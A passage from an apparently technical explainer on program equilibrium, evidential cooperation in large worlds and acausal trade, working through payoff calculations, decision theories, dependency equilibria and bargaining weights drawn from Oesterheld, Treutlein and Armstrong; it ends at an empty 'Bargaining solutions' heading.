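The belief gives a probability to each program the counterpart might have submitted. Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot and other programs to use this belief with a threshold rule. For each candidate, the adapted program works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed caution level.

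Suppose an adapted FairBot receives a belief of 70% FairBot, 20% CooperateBot and 10% DefectBot. The programs it can prove will cooperate total 90%, so it cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if the level is 0.95. If it cooperates and the counterpart is DefectBot, it earns 0. The adapted program has lost FairBot's guarantee against exploitation because its proofs, though still correct, may be about programs it isn't facing.

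Cooperation fails in this model if both players have what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations, meaning that they can switch to any action without changing what their counterparts observe. The proof also applies to each player separately, which implies that one such player is enough to rule out cooperation. In any equilibrium without randomisation, a player with undetectable deviations must make its best reply to the counterpart's action, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The counterpart can always get at least 1 by defecting too, so it won't keep cooperating for 0. An agent that nobody observes always has undetectable deviations, and so does a program that others can test only on some inputs, if it can tell the real game from a test.

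### How much information cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured the cases in between, using eight programs that included CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, a length-limited FairBot and its mirror image. Each program received a signal that could confuse its counterpart with similar programs. In one set of experiments, programs counted as similar if they acted alike, and in another, if their code had a similar structure.

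A signal's transparency, from 0 to 1, is the average share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that it removes. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves an average of 1.5 bits, about the uncertainty between three equally likely programs. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
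|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it under replicator dynamics. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and about 20% of meetings ended in mutual cooperation.

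These thresholds depend on the answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths that also affects the length-limited PrudentBot. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed here, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation can also appear at low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency rises. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim that more information helps in every game, because more information changes what the programs respond to as well as what they can detect.

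### Correlation in place of observation

The analysis so far assumes that the counterpart's program stays fixed when a player considers changing its own. The proposed substitute for observation drops that assumption. If two agents make decisions in similar ways, each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, even though neither choice affects the other.

Suppose the counterpart decides exactly as the agent does with probability *q*. Otherwise it acts independently and cooperates with probability *b*. An agent that cooperates then expects

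2*q* + (1 − *q*) × 2*b*,

and an agent that defects expects

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 + 2*b*).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2*q* − 1, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 1/2. The value of *b* affects how much the agent earns but not which action is better.

| | *q* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.4, *b* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.6, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.92 | 1.88 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
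| Agent defects | 1.12 | 2.08 | 1.08 | 1.72 |

Cooperating always costs the agent 1 point. It also makes the counterpart's cooperation more likely by *q*, and that cooperation is worth 2 points.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives the rule for other payoffs. Cooperating is worthwhile if the benefit of receiving cooperation, multiplied by the difference between the counterpart's probability of cooperating when the agent cooperates and when the agent defects, exceeds the cost of giving it. If the counterpart is 80% likely to match the agent's choice either way, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. The standard payoffs meet this condition because the benefit is twice the cost.

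An agent can be confident that its counterpart will cooperate and still expect more from defecting. Suppose the agent thinks the counterpart has a 90% chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates and a 50% chance if the agent defects. These probabilities differ by only 0.4, so the agent expects a payoff of 1.8 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

The correlation is in the agent's beliefs, and a record of past games may not show it. If two similar agents have both cooperated a hundred times, their choices never varied, so the record contains no correlation to measure. Someone who didn't yet know what either agent would do could still learn a lot about one agent's choice by seeing the other's.

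### Three decision theories

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree mainly about whether an agent should use these conditional expectations. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. The agent can't affect the counterpart's choice, so defecting gains 1 point, even if *q* is 1 and the counterpart is a perfect copy. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it, so it recommends cooperating when *q* is above 1/2.

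Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced each possible answer, wherever that procedure is running. If *q* is the chance that the counterpart runs the same procedure, the threshold is again 1/2. The two theories can recommend different choices when the correlation has another source. Suppose *q* is 0.6, but 0.2 of that comes from an outside influence that pushes both agents towards the same choice. Under functional decision theory, only the remaining 0.4 counts, which is below the threshold, so the agent should defect.

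A thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Oesterheld discusses, shows why someone might want to exclude outside influences. A gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum protects against the abscesses, which kill 89% of carriers who chew it and 99% of carriers who don't. Chewers still die more often overall, because most of them carry the gene. An agent that avoided gum because chewing is evidence of the gene would give up the protection without changing whether it has the gene.

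Oesterheld replies that similar decision procedures are correlated in a different way. If an agent's procedure leads it to cooperate, every other copy of that procedure must logically cooperate in the same situation. He also argues that evidential decision theory may recommend chewing the gum after all, since someone who turns it down because of the statistics learns little about whether a gene gave them the urge to chew.

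Causal decision theory allows cooperation with copies that don't exist yet. An agent that expects someone to copy it tonight can commit today to cooperating, and the commitment causes the copies to cooperate. This doesn't help with civilisations that already exist elsewhere, because no commitment made now can affect them.

Philosophers disagree about causal decision theory. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers sided with the theory on Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% sided against it. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor the causal theory. An agent unsure which theory is right is also unsure whether any value of *q* gives it a reason to cooperate.

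### When learning more makes cooperation harder

Oesterheld adapts a game that Hofstadter devised, in which 20 people each send a reply of C (cooperate) or D (defect). C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. If each of the others decides as the agent does with probability *q*, the agent gains an average of 38*q* dollars by cooperating and gives up $5, so a *q* of about 13% is enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

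Now suppose the postal worker has become very good at predicting the replies and tells each player what the others will do. If a player hears that 18 of the other 19 will defect, cooperating gives no further evidence about what they will do, so the player defects. The others hear much the same and defect too. A player who hears that everyone else will cooperate also defects, because defecting still gains $5.

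More information helped the programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments because it revealed the rule the other program was following. But the postal worker reveals the others' actions, and once a player knows those, its own choice gives it almost no further evidence about them. An acausal trader never learns the others' actions. This isolation makes conditional programs fail, but it also preserves the correlation between the trader's choice and the others' choices.

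Oesterheld also describes a way for better-informed agents to keep cooperating. An "updateless" agent follows the policy it would have committed to before it got the new information. Before anyone speaks to the postal worker, each player would want to commit to cooperating regardless of the prediction, since similar players would then probably do the same.

### Many unseen agents

Oesterheld thinks the argument from similarity rarely matters on Earth, because people usually know a good deal about how others behave. ECL applies that argument to agents that can't observe each other at all. ECL starts from the claim that the universe is probably large enough to contain many distant agents that make decisions much as humans do but have different values. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, does not currently treat ECL as a research priority, according to CLR's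 *Overview* of the topic.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a place where little suffering is left. It can add 1 unit to its own goal or 100 units to the goals of similar agents elsewhere. A distant agent cares about art and has nearly run out of ways to make its world more interesting, but it could relieve a lot of suffering with little effort. If the two agents think alike, each one's choice to help the other is evidence that the other will help it too.

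Having many agents doesn't automatically make a weak correlation enough to justify cooperating. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to give 2 points to one other agent chosen at random, and *n* others face the same choice. If each decides as the agent does with probability *q*, cooperating brings an average of *nq* extra cooperators. Each of them has only a 1 in *n* chance of picking this agent, so the expected return is still 2*q*, and cooperating is still worthwhile only if *q* is above 1/2.

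Having many possible counterparts helps when one favour benefits many of them at once. This can happen in ECL because agents may care about their values wherever those values are realised. A civilisation that reduces suffering in its own region benefits every agent anywhere that wants less suffering. The returns from many weakly correlated agents then add up. If cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, the agent can expect 10 million more cooperators. That figure stays the same even if a much larger group ignores the idea.

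ECL also doesn't require the agents who receive help to be able to return it. Oesterheld imagines a long list of people who don't know their own positions. Each can either take $5 or give $2 each to at least three people further down. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, but every cooperator gives up $5 so that others receive at least $6, so people who decide alike do better on average by cooperating. Someone who knew they were at the top of the list wouldn't have this reason to cooperate, because nobody above them could help them.

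An agent's cooperation might in principle be evidence that some other agents defect. Oesterheld argues that such negative correlations can't be widespread. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always make the same choice. In a group of *n* agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero in a large group.

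### What one type expects from all the others

Treutlein put ECL into a version of Harsanyi's framework. Each of *n* civilisations has a type drawn from a common prior, and the type determines its values and what it can do for the values of others. Payoffs are additively separable. They are also anonymous, meaning that what one civilisation contributes to another depends only on their types and not on which regions they occupy. If every civilisation of the same type takes the same action, a civilisation of type *t* expects

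*u*(*t* → *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*t′* → *t*).

Here *u*(*t′* → *t*) is what one civilisation of type *t′* contributes to the values of type *t*, and *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the posterior probability that a civilisation of type *t* assigns to a given other civilisation being of type *t′*. The sum runs over all types, including *t*. The first term is what the civilisation does for its own values, and the rest is what it expects everyone else to do for them. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters.

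One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types. A civilisation can contribute 3 points to its own type's values, or it can share by contributing 2 points to each type's values. Sharing costs 1 point and gives 2, as cooperation does under the standard payoffs. With ten other civilisations, the totals are:

- If everyone shares, each civilisation expects 2 + 10 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 22.
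- If nobody shares, each expects 3 + 10 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) = 18.

With only one other civilisation, sharing gives 4 points and not sharing gives 4.5, so sharing is worse even if the two decisions match perfectly. Half the time, the other civilisation has the same values as the agent. Its sharing then lowers the payoff to those values by 1 point and helps a type that may not be present. The rest of the time, its sharing gives the agent 2 points. On average, the other civilisation's sharing is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, less than the 1 point the agent loses by sharing. Each additional civilisation adds another 0.5 points, so sharing is better once there are more than two others.

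In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each civilisation takes everyone else's actions as fixed, so sharing only lowers the first term from 3 to 2. No civilisation shares, whether there are ten others or a billion. Treutlein proves that in every additively separable and anonymous game of this kind, each type in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium does what is best for its own values in its own region, whatever it believes about the others.

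### Dependency equilibria

Treutlein therefore turns to the dependency equilibrium, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a joint belief about everyone's actions, given their types. If the belief gives an action positive probability, the player's expected payoff conditional on taking that action must be at least as high as it would be conditional on taking any other. The better-known correlated equilibrium also allows players' actions to depend on each other, but it tests a deviation by holding the others' actions fixed.

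In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent who is certain that both players will cooperate gives defecting a probability of zero, so its expected payoff conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn's definition of a dependency equilibrium solves this by using a series of beliefs that approach certainty. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.99 to both players cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting. Its expected payoff is then 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. The same is true at 0.999 and at every later step, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

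Less certain beliefs can qualify too. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.125. The counterpart then cooperates with probability 0.75 if the agent cooperates and 0.25 if the agent defects. The difference is exactly 1/2, the threshold for *q*, so both actions have an expected payoff of 1.5 and neither player has a reason to prefer either action.

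Treutlein proves that if the players' actions are independent in every belief in the series, the dependency equilibrium is just an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Every Bayesian Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so self-interested play is still possible.

### Why the theorem doesn't say what to do

Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to games with private types. A plan is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every type at least as high an expected payoff as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium does.

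The proof constructs a belief that everyone almost certainly follows the plan, with a tiny chance that everyone plays the Nash equilibrium instead. An agent that departs from the plan takes its own departure as evidence that the others have departed too. It then expects at most its Nash payoff, which is no better than what the plan gives it. The belief also includes an even smaller chance of any action that neither the plan nor the Nash equilibrium uses, and the others play their Nash strategies in that case too.

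A slightly more complex prisoner's dilemma shows how much this allows. Two agents each have 1 point and can give any part of it to the other, who receives twice the amount given. In the Nash equilibrium, neither gives anything and each ends up with 1. Every plan in the table is a dependency equilibrium.

| Agent gives | Counterpart gives | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
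| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The folk theorems for program games are just as permissive, but in those games a program carries out the punishment. Here only the agent's belief keeps it to the plan. Under the plan in which each gives 0.1, that belief is strange. An agent that considered giving 0.2 would have to expect its counterpart to give nothing, as if its own generosity were evidence of the counterpart's selfishness. If the two think alike, it seems more natural to expect the counterpart to give 0.2 as well. An agent with that belief would want to give everything, so the plan would no longer be an equilibrium.

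Treutlein acknowledges that the concept barely narrows down what an agent should believe. The definition also assumes that all players hold the same belief about how actions depend on each other. He considers this assumption too strong unless something like repeated play or mutual simulation makes their beliefs converge.

Similarity between agents rules out some plans that would suit only one of them. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Another player, Dana, has just as much reason to make an exception for herself. If they reason alike, Dennis's decision to exempt himself is evidence that the others are exempting themselves too, so he gains nothing from it.

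This works well when everyone is in the same position. When agents have different resources and goals, it is unclear which of one agent's choices corresponds to which of another's, so an agent can't tell how much to expect in return for a given favour. Treutlein uses bargaining theory to select one plan.

### Counterparts that may not reason this way

A dependency equilibrium assumes that every player maximises its conditional expected payoff. Treutlein relaxes this assumption by splitting each type into cooperators, which reason as the agent does, and players that choose independently. The agent's own choice is no evidence of what the independent players will do, so their contributions are the same whether it cooperates or not and do not affect its decision.

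To decide whether a plan is worthwhile, the agent therefore multiplies each type's posterior probability by the chance that a civilisation of that type is a cooperator. In the example with two types, suppose that chance is *c* for both. Each other civilisation is then worth 0.5*c* points on average, and the agent still loses 1 point by sharing. If *c* is 1/2, sharing is worthwhile when there are more than four others, and if *c* is 1/100, when there are more than 200. Doubt that applies equally to all civilisations raises the number needed, but it doesn't change the decision in a large enough universe.

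Uneven doubt can change it. Suppose the agent thinks that 90% of civilisations with its own values are cooperators but only 30% of those with the other values are. The contributions per civilisation become

0.5 × 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = −0.15.

Sharing now loses points no matter how many civilisations there are. If 90% of the agent's own type cooperate, more than 45% of the other type must also cooperate before sharing can produce a net gain.

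The same calculation works without dividing the types. The weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the agent's own type and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the other. Scaled to add to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25. In a large universe, the agent should act as if everyone were a cooperator and only a quarter of them had the other values, even though its posterior for those values is one-half. Treutlein shows that a suitable prior over types can always reproduce these relative weights, so he leaves the division out of the rest of his model.

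The division is a simplification, since similarity comes in degrees. Treutlein suggests treating a partly similar civilisation as one that might or might not be a cooperator. He also doubts that the remaining civilisations would make completely independent choices, because an agent that cooperates may have some reason to think they are more likely to defect.

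## How gains from trade shrink as partners become less certain

In Treutlein's sharing example, a civilisation either shared or didn't, so doubt about the others could only affect whether it shared. Many favours vary in size, though, so an agent that doubts its partner can give less, and a partner that doubts the agent can do the same.

Armstrong modelled this in a series of posts that begins with *Acausal trade* (2017). His model has *N* separate rooms, and each has some probability of containing an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up some utility to raise another agent's. The agents never interact, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong keeps the number of rooms finite, treats a deal as fair if both sides gain equally, and sets aside agreements that agents might be said to have made before they existed.

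### Why doubt counts twice

In Armstrong's main example, each of two agents can give up some of its own utility to raise the other's, and it gives up more for each additional unit of help. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by *x*, the next small increase loses it *x* per unit, so giving *x* in total loses it *x*²/2. If both agents certainly exist and reason alike, each gives 1 unit, loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2. Beyond that point, each further increase would lose an agent more than it gets back.

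Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability *q*. An agent that gives *x* can expect *qx* in return, for a gain of *qx* − *x*²/2. The gain is largest when *x* equals *q*, where it is *q*²/2.

| Probability that the other exists | Each gives | Expects to receive | Pays | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
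| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

When *q* halves, the partner is half as likely to exist. If it does exist, it gives half as much, because it has the same doubts about the agent. The expected gain therefore falls to a quarter. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease".

Giving less is still the right response, because if both agents went on giving 1 unit, each would gain *q* − 1/2, which is zero at *q* = 0.5 and negative below it. Giving less keeps the trade worthwhile at any *q* above zero, but only because the giver loses almost nothing by giving the first bit of help. Under the standard payoffs, halving a favour halves both what the giver loses and what the recipient gains, so the threshold for *q* stays at 1/2 however small the favour is.

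A partner that exists might still not deliver. Suppose a partner has an 80% chance of existing, a 50% chance of correctly guessing what the agent values, and a 50% chance of deciding as the agent does. If these are independent, the chance *q* that the partner delivers is 0.2, and the gain is 0.02, or 4% of what two partners certain to deliver would get.

If an agent knows that *n* others exist, and helping one doesn't reduce the resources needed to help another, its gain is *n*/2. A smaller network then reduces the gain only in proportion to *n*, without a double decrease. The gain shrinks faster than *n* if agents can help several others at once with fewer resources than they would need to help them separately.

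### Partners that are hard to trade with

Armstrong's later posts give several reasons to expect a low *q*. An agent with rare values knows that it exists, but distant agents can't know this. They have only general estimates of things like how often life evolves and what it tends to want. The agent may take its own existence as evidence that its kind is more common than it had thought, but only others of its kind have that evidence. The agent may be able to predict a promising partner very well and still get nothing, because the partner thinks agents of its kind hardly ever occur.

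Unusual agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a community of many humans with the same values who put one person in charge of all their resources, and this person's way of deciding happens to have no connection with anyone else's. Distant traders base their gifts on what they expect of humans in general, so the person in charge can give them nothing without receiving any less. The community can't plan to benefit from this, because the person's way of deciding would then no longer be unconnected by coincidence. Armstrong concludes that there might be no acausal trade at all if every agent were unusual enough.

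Some values are easier to serve than others. If one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, both can make green staples with almost no extra resources. Blue staples would work just as well for an agent that likes blue, but agents that like green and agents that like blue still compete over the colour of each staple. A goal can also be simple to describe but impossible to serve from a distance. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants a large network in which every member knows every other member's name. Members of a second network elsewhere wouldn't know the names of those in the first, so building one would not help. Some agents are so opposed that each would rather its partner did nothing than pursue any mixture of their goals, so they can offer each other only restraint.

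These differences might split agents into separate trade networks. An agent that accepts many ideas of a fair deal can join larger networks, but it will probably profit less from each partner. Armstrong suggests that an agent could belong to several networks for different reasons, but that the double decrease, or threats between networks, might make it better to belong to just one.

Designers can also build agents not to trade. *Acausal trade barriers*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes Clippy, which wants paperclips, and Stapley, which wants staples. If both cooperate, each gets 10 of what it wants, and if both defect, each gets 1. Clippy's designer then changes its goal so that it counts only the paperclips that exist because it was switched on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy was switched on, so a cooperative Stapley would make 10 paperclips either way. Those paperclips don't count,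 so Clippy scores about 0 for cooperating. If Clippy defects, it makes 1 paperclip itself, which counts. With the same change to Stapley's goal, both agents defect.

The change doesn't cover the case where Clippy thinks distant agents may be simulating it. Clippy could then have reason to please them, since they would control what happens to it. Armstrong proposed fixing this by making the goal apply only in a universe that follows known physics, but the agent would then make poor decisions if it really were in a simulation.

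Agents like these also reduce trade among the other agents. If designers built half of all potential partners this way and the other agents expected it, *q* would halve and the gain from each possible partner would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

### Square-root and logarithmic returns

Treutlein examined the same effect among many civilisations of two equally common types. Each civilisation divides one unit of resources between the two types' values, and each value gains the square root of what the civilisation spends on it. A civilisation expects any other to share its type with probability *p*. Because there are so many others, its own contribution to its values hardly matters.

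Without trade, civilisations of the agent's type each contribute 1 to its values and the others contribute nothing, for an average of *p*. Under a compromise, every civilisation contributes *a* to its own type's values and *b* to the other's, where *a*² + *b*² = 1. The average is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is highest when *a* and *b* are in the same ratio as *p* and 1 − *p*, which gives √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Compared with no trade, the gain is

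√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))/*p* − 1.

At *p* = 0.75, each civilisation spends 10% of its resources on the other type's values. The agent's values receive √0.9, or about 0.95, from three-quarters of the others and √0.1, or about 0.32, from the remaining quarter. The average is 0.791, which is 5.4% more than the 0.75 they would receive without trade. If everyone split their resources equally, as they should at *p* = 0.5, the average would be 0.707, and both types would do worse than without trade.

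In Treutlein's other example, spending on a value produces a gain equal to the logarithm of the amount spent. Each civilisation has *r* units, and spending one unit or less on a value does no good. The best plan spends a share of 1 − *p* on the other type's values. The table compares the two examples with a ceiling of (1 − *p*)/*p*, which agents would reach if they could serve both types' values as fully as they now serve one.

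| Probability that others share the agent's type | Ceiling | Square root | Logarithm, *r* = 100 | Logarithm, *r* = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.005% | 0 | 0.7% |

The returns curve determines how much an agent gives up to help another. With square-root returns, an agent that gives away a tenth of its resources loses about 5% of what it could do for its own values, and provides 32% of what it could do for the other agent's values by giving everything. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, the same agent loses 0.5% and provides 89%. When helping takes so little from an agent, it has little reason to give less as it becomes less sure that the other will reciprocate. Doubt then reduces the gain only about once, through the lower chance of reciprocation and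 not again through smaller gifts, and the gain stays close to the ceiling.

If returns were linear, moving a unit of resources from one type's values to the other's would set the first back exactly as much as it benefited the second, so the agent would lose by trading at any *p* above 1/2.

It is unclear which curve is realistic. Treutlein took the logarithmic case from Eric Drexler, who uses it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* to argue that if total resources grew a thousandfold, getting a reasonable share of the growth would matter far more than whether that share was 50% or 90%. Drexler adds that even a logarithm may flatten too slowly, since most people would care more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a huge windfall. By contrast, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that very wealthy people would soon satisfy any desires with diminishing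 returns, so any linear preferences they had would determine most of their spending. If that is right, the favourable results in the right-hand column apply to the agents with the least left to spend.

### Why posterior beliefs set the gains

In all these examples, half of all civilisations are of each type on average, yet the gain ranges from 93% to nothing. The agent's posterior probability that others share its type varies down each column.

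If chance tossed a separate coin for each civilisation's type, half the others would differ from the agent, and the gain with square-root returns would be 41%. If chance tossed one coin for the whole universe, each type would still have a prior probability of one-half, but an agent that knew its own type would know that everyone else shared it. Then *p* would be 1, and every formula gives a gain of zero. The joint prior for trading and self-sufficient agents was between these two cases. It gave each type a posterior probability of 0.8 that another agent was the same type, so the gain with square-root returns would be 3%.

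Unequal priors reduce the gains from trade much less. In Treutlein's example, one type is three times as common as the other, but each civilisation's type is drawn independently, so both types have the same posterior beliefs. Without trade, the common type's values receive 0.75 and the rare type's receive 0.25. Under the compromise Treutlein uses, these rise to 0.92 and 0.39. The rare type gains proportionally more because it expects most other civilisations to have something to offer it.

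### Whether large numbers make up for low probabilities

After listing these obstacles, Armstrong suggests that there may be so many possible agents that a lot of acausal trade happens anyway. Whether it does depends mainly on how many of them want the same things.

If every possible partner wants something different, the agent has to do each a separate favour. In the room model, *n* possible partners are then worth *nq*²/2.

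| Possible partners | Probability that each is real | Expected number of real partners | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 5 |

Adding candidates can offset a lower probability here, but a hundredfold drop requires ten thousand times as many. The calculation also assumes that the agent loses no points by identifying and delivering each favour. At *q* = 0.01, a candidate is worth only 0.00005 points. If working out what it wants uses more points than that, trading with it is a net loss, and adding more candidates like it increases the loss.

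Gains from trade shrink less when many possible agents share the same values. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 possible agents, each agent has a 1% chance of being real, and the members of each group all want the same thing. An agent that knows it exists expects about 11 members in its own group, including itself, and 10 in the other. If everyone gives *x* to the other group's values, the agent's values gain 10*x* and lose about 11*x*²/2. The best gift is about 0.91, which gives the agent's values a net gain of about 4.5, compared with 0.05 from 1,000 possible partners who all wanted different things. The agent can't tell which candidates are real, but it can be almost certain that some are, so it has little reason to give less. Armstrong likewise expects agents to find popular values easier to trade with.

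Adding more civilisations can't raise the percentage gain above the limit set by *p*. In Treutlein's square-root example with independent and equally likely types, the gain is 5% with one other civilisation, 12% with two, 30% with ten and 40% with a hundred. The gain rises because the agent's own contribution to its values matters less as civilisations are added, but it never exceeds 41%. If *p* were 0.9, each civilisation would gain only 0.6%, even if there were infinitely many. The total gain would still be huge, which may be enough for an agent that adds up value across the universe.

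Adding kinds of values can raise or lower the gains from trade. If half of all civilisations share the agent's values and the other half divide equally among ten other types, the gain drops from 41% to 5%, because each favour now reaches fewer partners. But if there are a hundred equally likely types, including the agent's own, trade makes each type ten times better off, since without it only 1% of civilisations would do anything for the agent's values. The number of types alone doesn't determine the gain, so the agent should compare its posterior for its own type with its posterior for each of the others. Treutlein warns that if there are about as many types as civilisations, the situation may resemble one with only a few players, since the agent then expects only a few civilisations of any given type.

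Having many partners helps most when everyone values some of the same things. In Forethought's example, a million people each value a private good a thousand times as much as a shared good. If they all switch their spending to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off. For agents that can't interact, Forethought considers those whose decisions are correlated with the agent's own, and uses the ratio of the number that share its wider values to the number that share its private ones. As in Treutlein's model, equal doubt about both groups doesn't matter. But if nearly all the correlated agents also share the agent's private values, the ratio is close to 1 and having many of them hardly helps. The Forethought writers disagree about how closely decision-making and values are correlated.

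Not everyone changes how much they spend on shared goods when those goods become cheaper. Forethought notes that people today tend to spend a fixed fraction of their resources on such goods, whatever the price. An agent with preferences like these would spend the same amount no matter how many others matched its spending.

Diminishing returns can also work against trade if they apply to the universe as a whole. An agent that adds up value across the universe values a one-in-a-million chance of a million partners as much as one certain partner. Armstrong points out that this isn't true of an agent that gives less weight to each additional copy of what it wants. If the agent valued the square root of the total, a million partners would be worth 1,000 times as much as one, so a one-in-a-million chance of them would be worth a thousandth as much as one certain partner.

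## Agreeing on a compromise without knowing who is party to it

The gains in Treutlein's examples assume that every civilisation carries out its part of the same plan. The civilisations can't interact, so each has to work out that plan separately. Almost any plan that leaves everyone better off than self-interested play is a dependency equilibrium, so being an equilibrium isn't enough to single out one plan. Treutlein therefore treats the choice as a bargaining problem, although nobody bargains. The hope is that one solution will be a Schelling point, an option that people pick without communicating because they expect others to find it obvious too.

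### Why everyone needs the same weights

An agent that compromises between different sets of values has to decide how to weigh a gain for one against a loss for another. A theorem by Harsanyi implies that if the agent's ranking of outcomes always respects unanimous preferences, it maximises a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, but the theorem doesn't specify the weights.

Treutlein proves that, when payoffs are additively separable, cooperators who all use the same positive weights reach a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If their weights differ and each agent can shift smoothly between serving one set of values and another, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

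Suppose two agents each divide one unit of resources between their own values and the other's. Each amount an agent spends on a set of values benefits those values by the square root of that amount. The table shows what happens if both agents favour their own values.

| Weight on own values against the other's | Spent on own values | Each agent's total payoff | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
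| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.414 | 100% |
| 2 to 1 | 80% | 1.342 | 82% |
| 3 to 1 | 90% | 1.265 | 64% |
| 10 to 1 | 99% | 1.095 | 23% |
| No compromise | 100% | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, an agent can give up another 0.01 points on its own values to provide about 0.02 on the other's. If both do this, each gains about 0.01, so their original plan was wasteful. Too much generosity is just as wasteful, since both agents again end up with 1.342 if each gives the other's values twice the weight of its own.

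Common weights don't guarantee an acceptable deal, though. If both agents give the first agent's values twice the weight of the second's, the first gets 1.789 and the second gets 0.894. That outcome is Pareto optimal, but the second agent would get 1 without a compromise.

With linear returns, even the right weights may not determine what an agent should do. If moving a point from one set of values to the other never changes the weighted sum, many divisions are equally good, and two agents may choose incompatible ones. Treutlein thinks this would rarely happen in practice.

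### Putting utilities on a common scale

Utility functions have no natural scale. Doubling all of an agent's payoffs leaves its preferences unchanged but would double its influence on a sum of everyone's payoffs. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the payoffs so that each agent's payoffs have the same variance across the possible outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, this gives everyone an equal chance of changing the collective choice.

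Treutlein objects that it can leave an agent worse off than no deal. In the following example, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 does what is best for itself | Player 2 does the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does what is best for itself | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 does the alternative | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

The two players' payoffs have the same variance, so rescaling doesn't change their relative weight. The sum of their payoffs is highest when player 1 gives up 1 point so that player 2 gains 3. Player 2 can't repay this, because its own alternative hurts both of them. Player 1 ends up with −1 and would do better to refuse. Treutlein concludes that agents should choose an outcome directly, starting from what each would get without a compromise, and derive the weights afterwards.

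### Bargaining solutions

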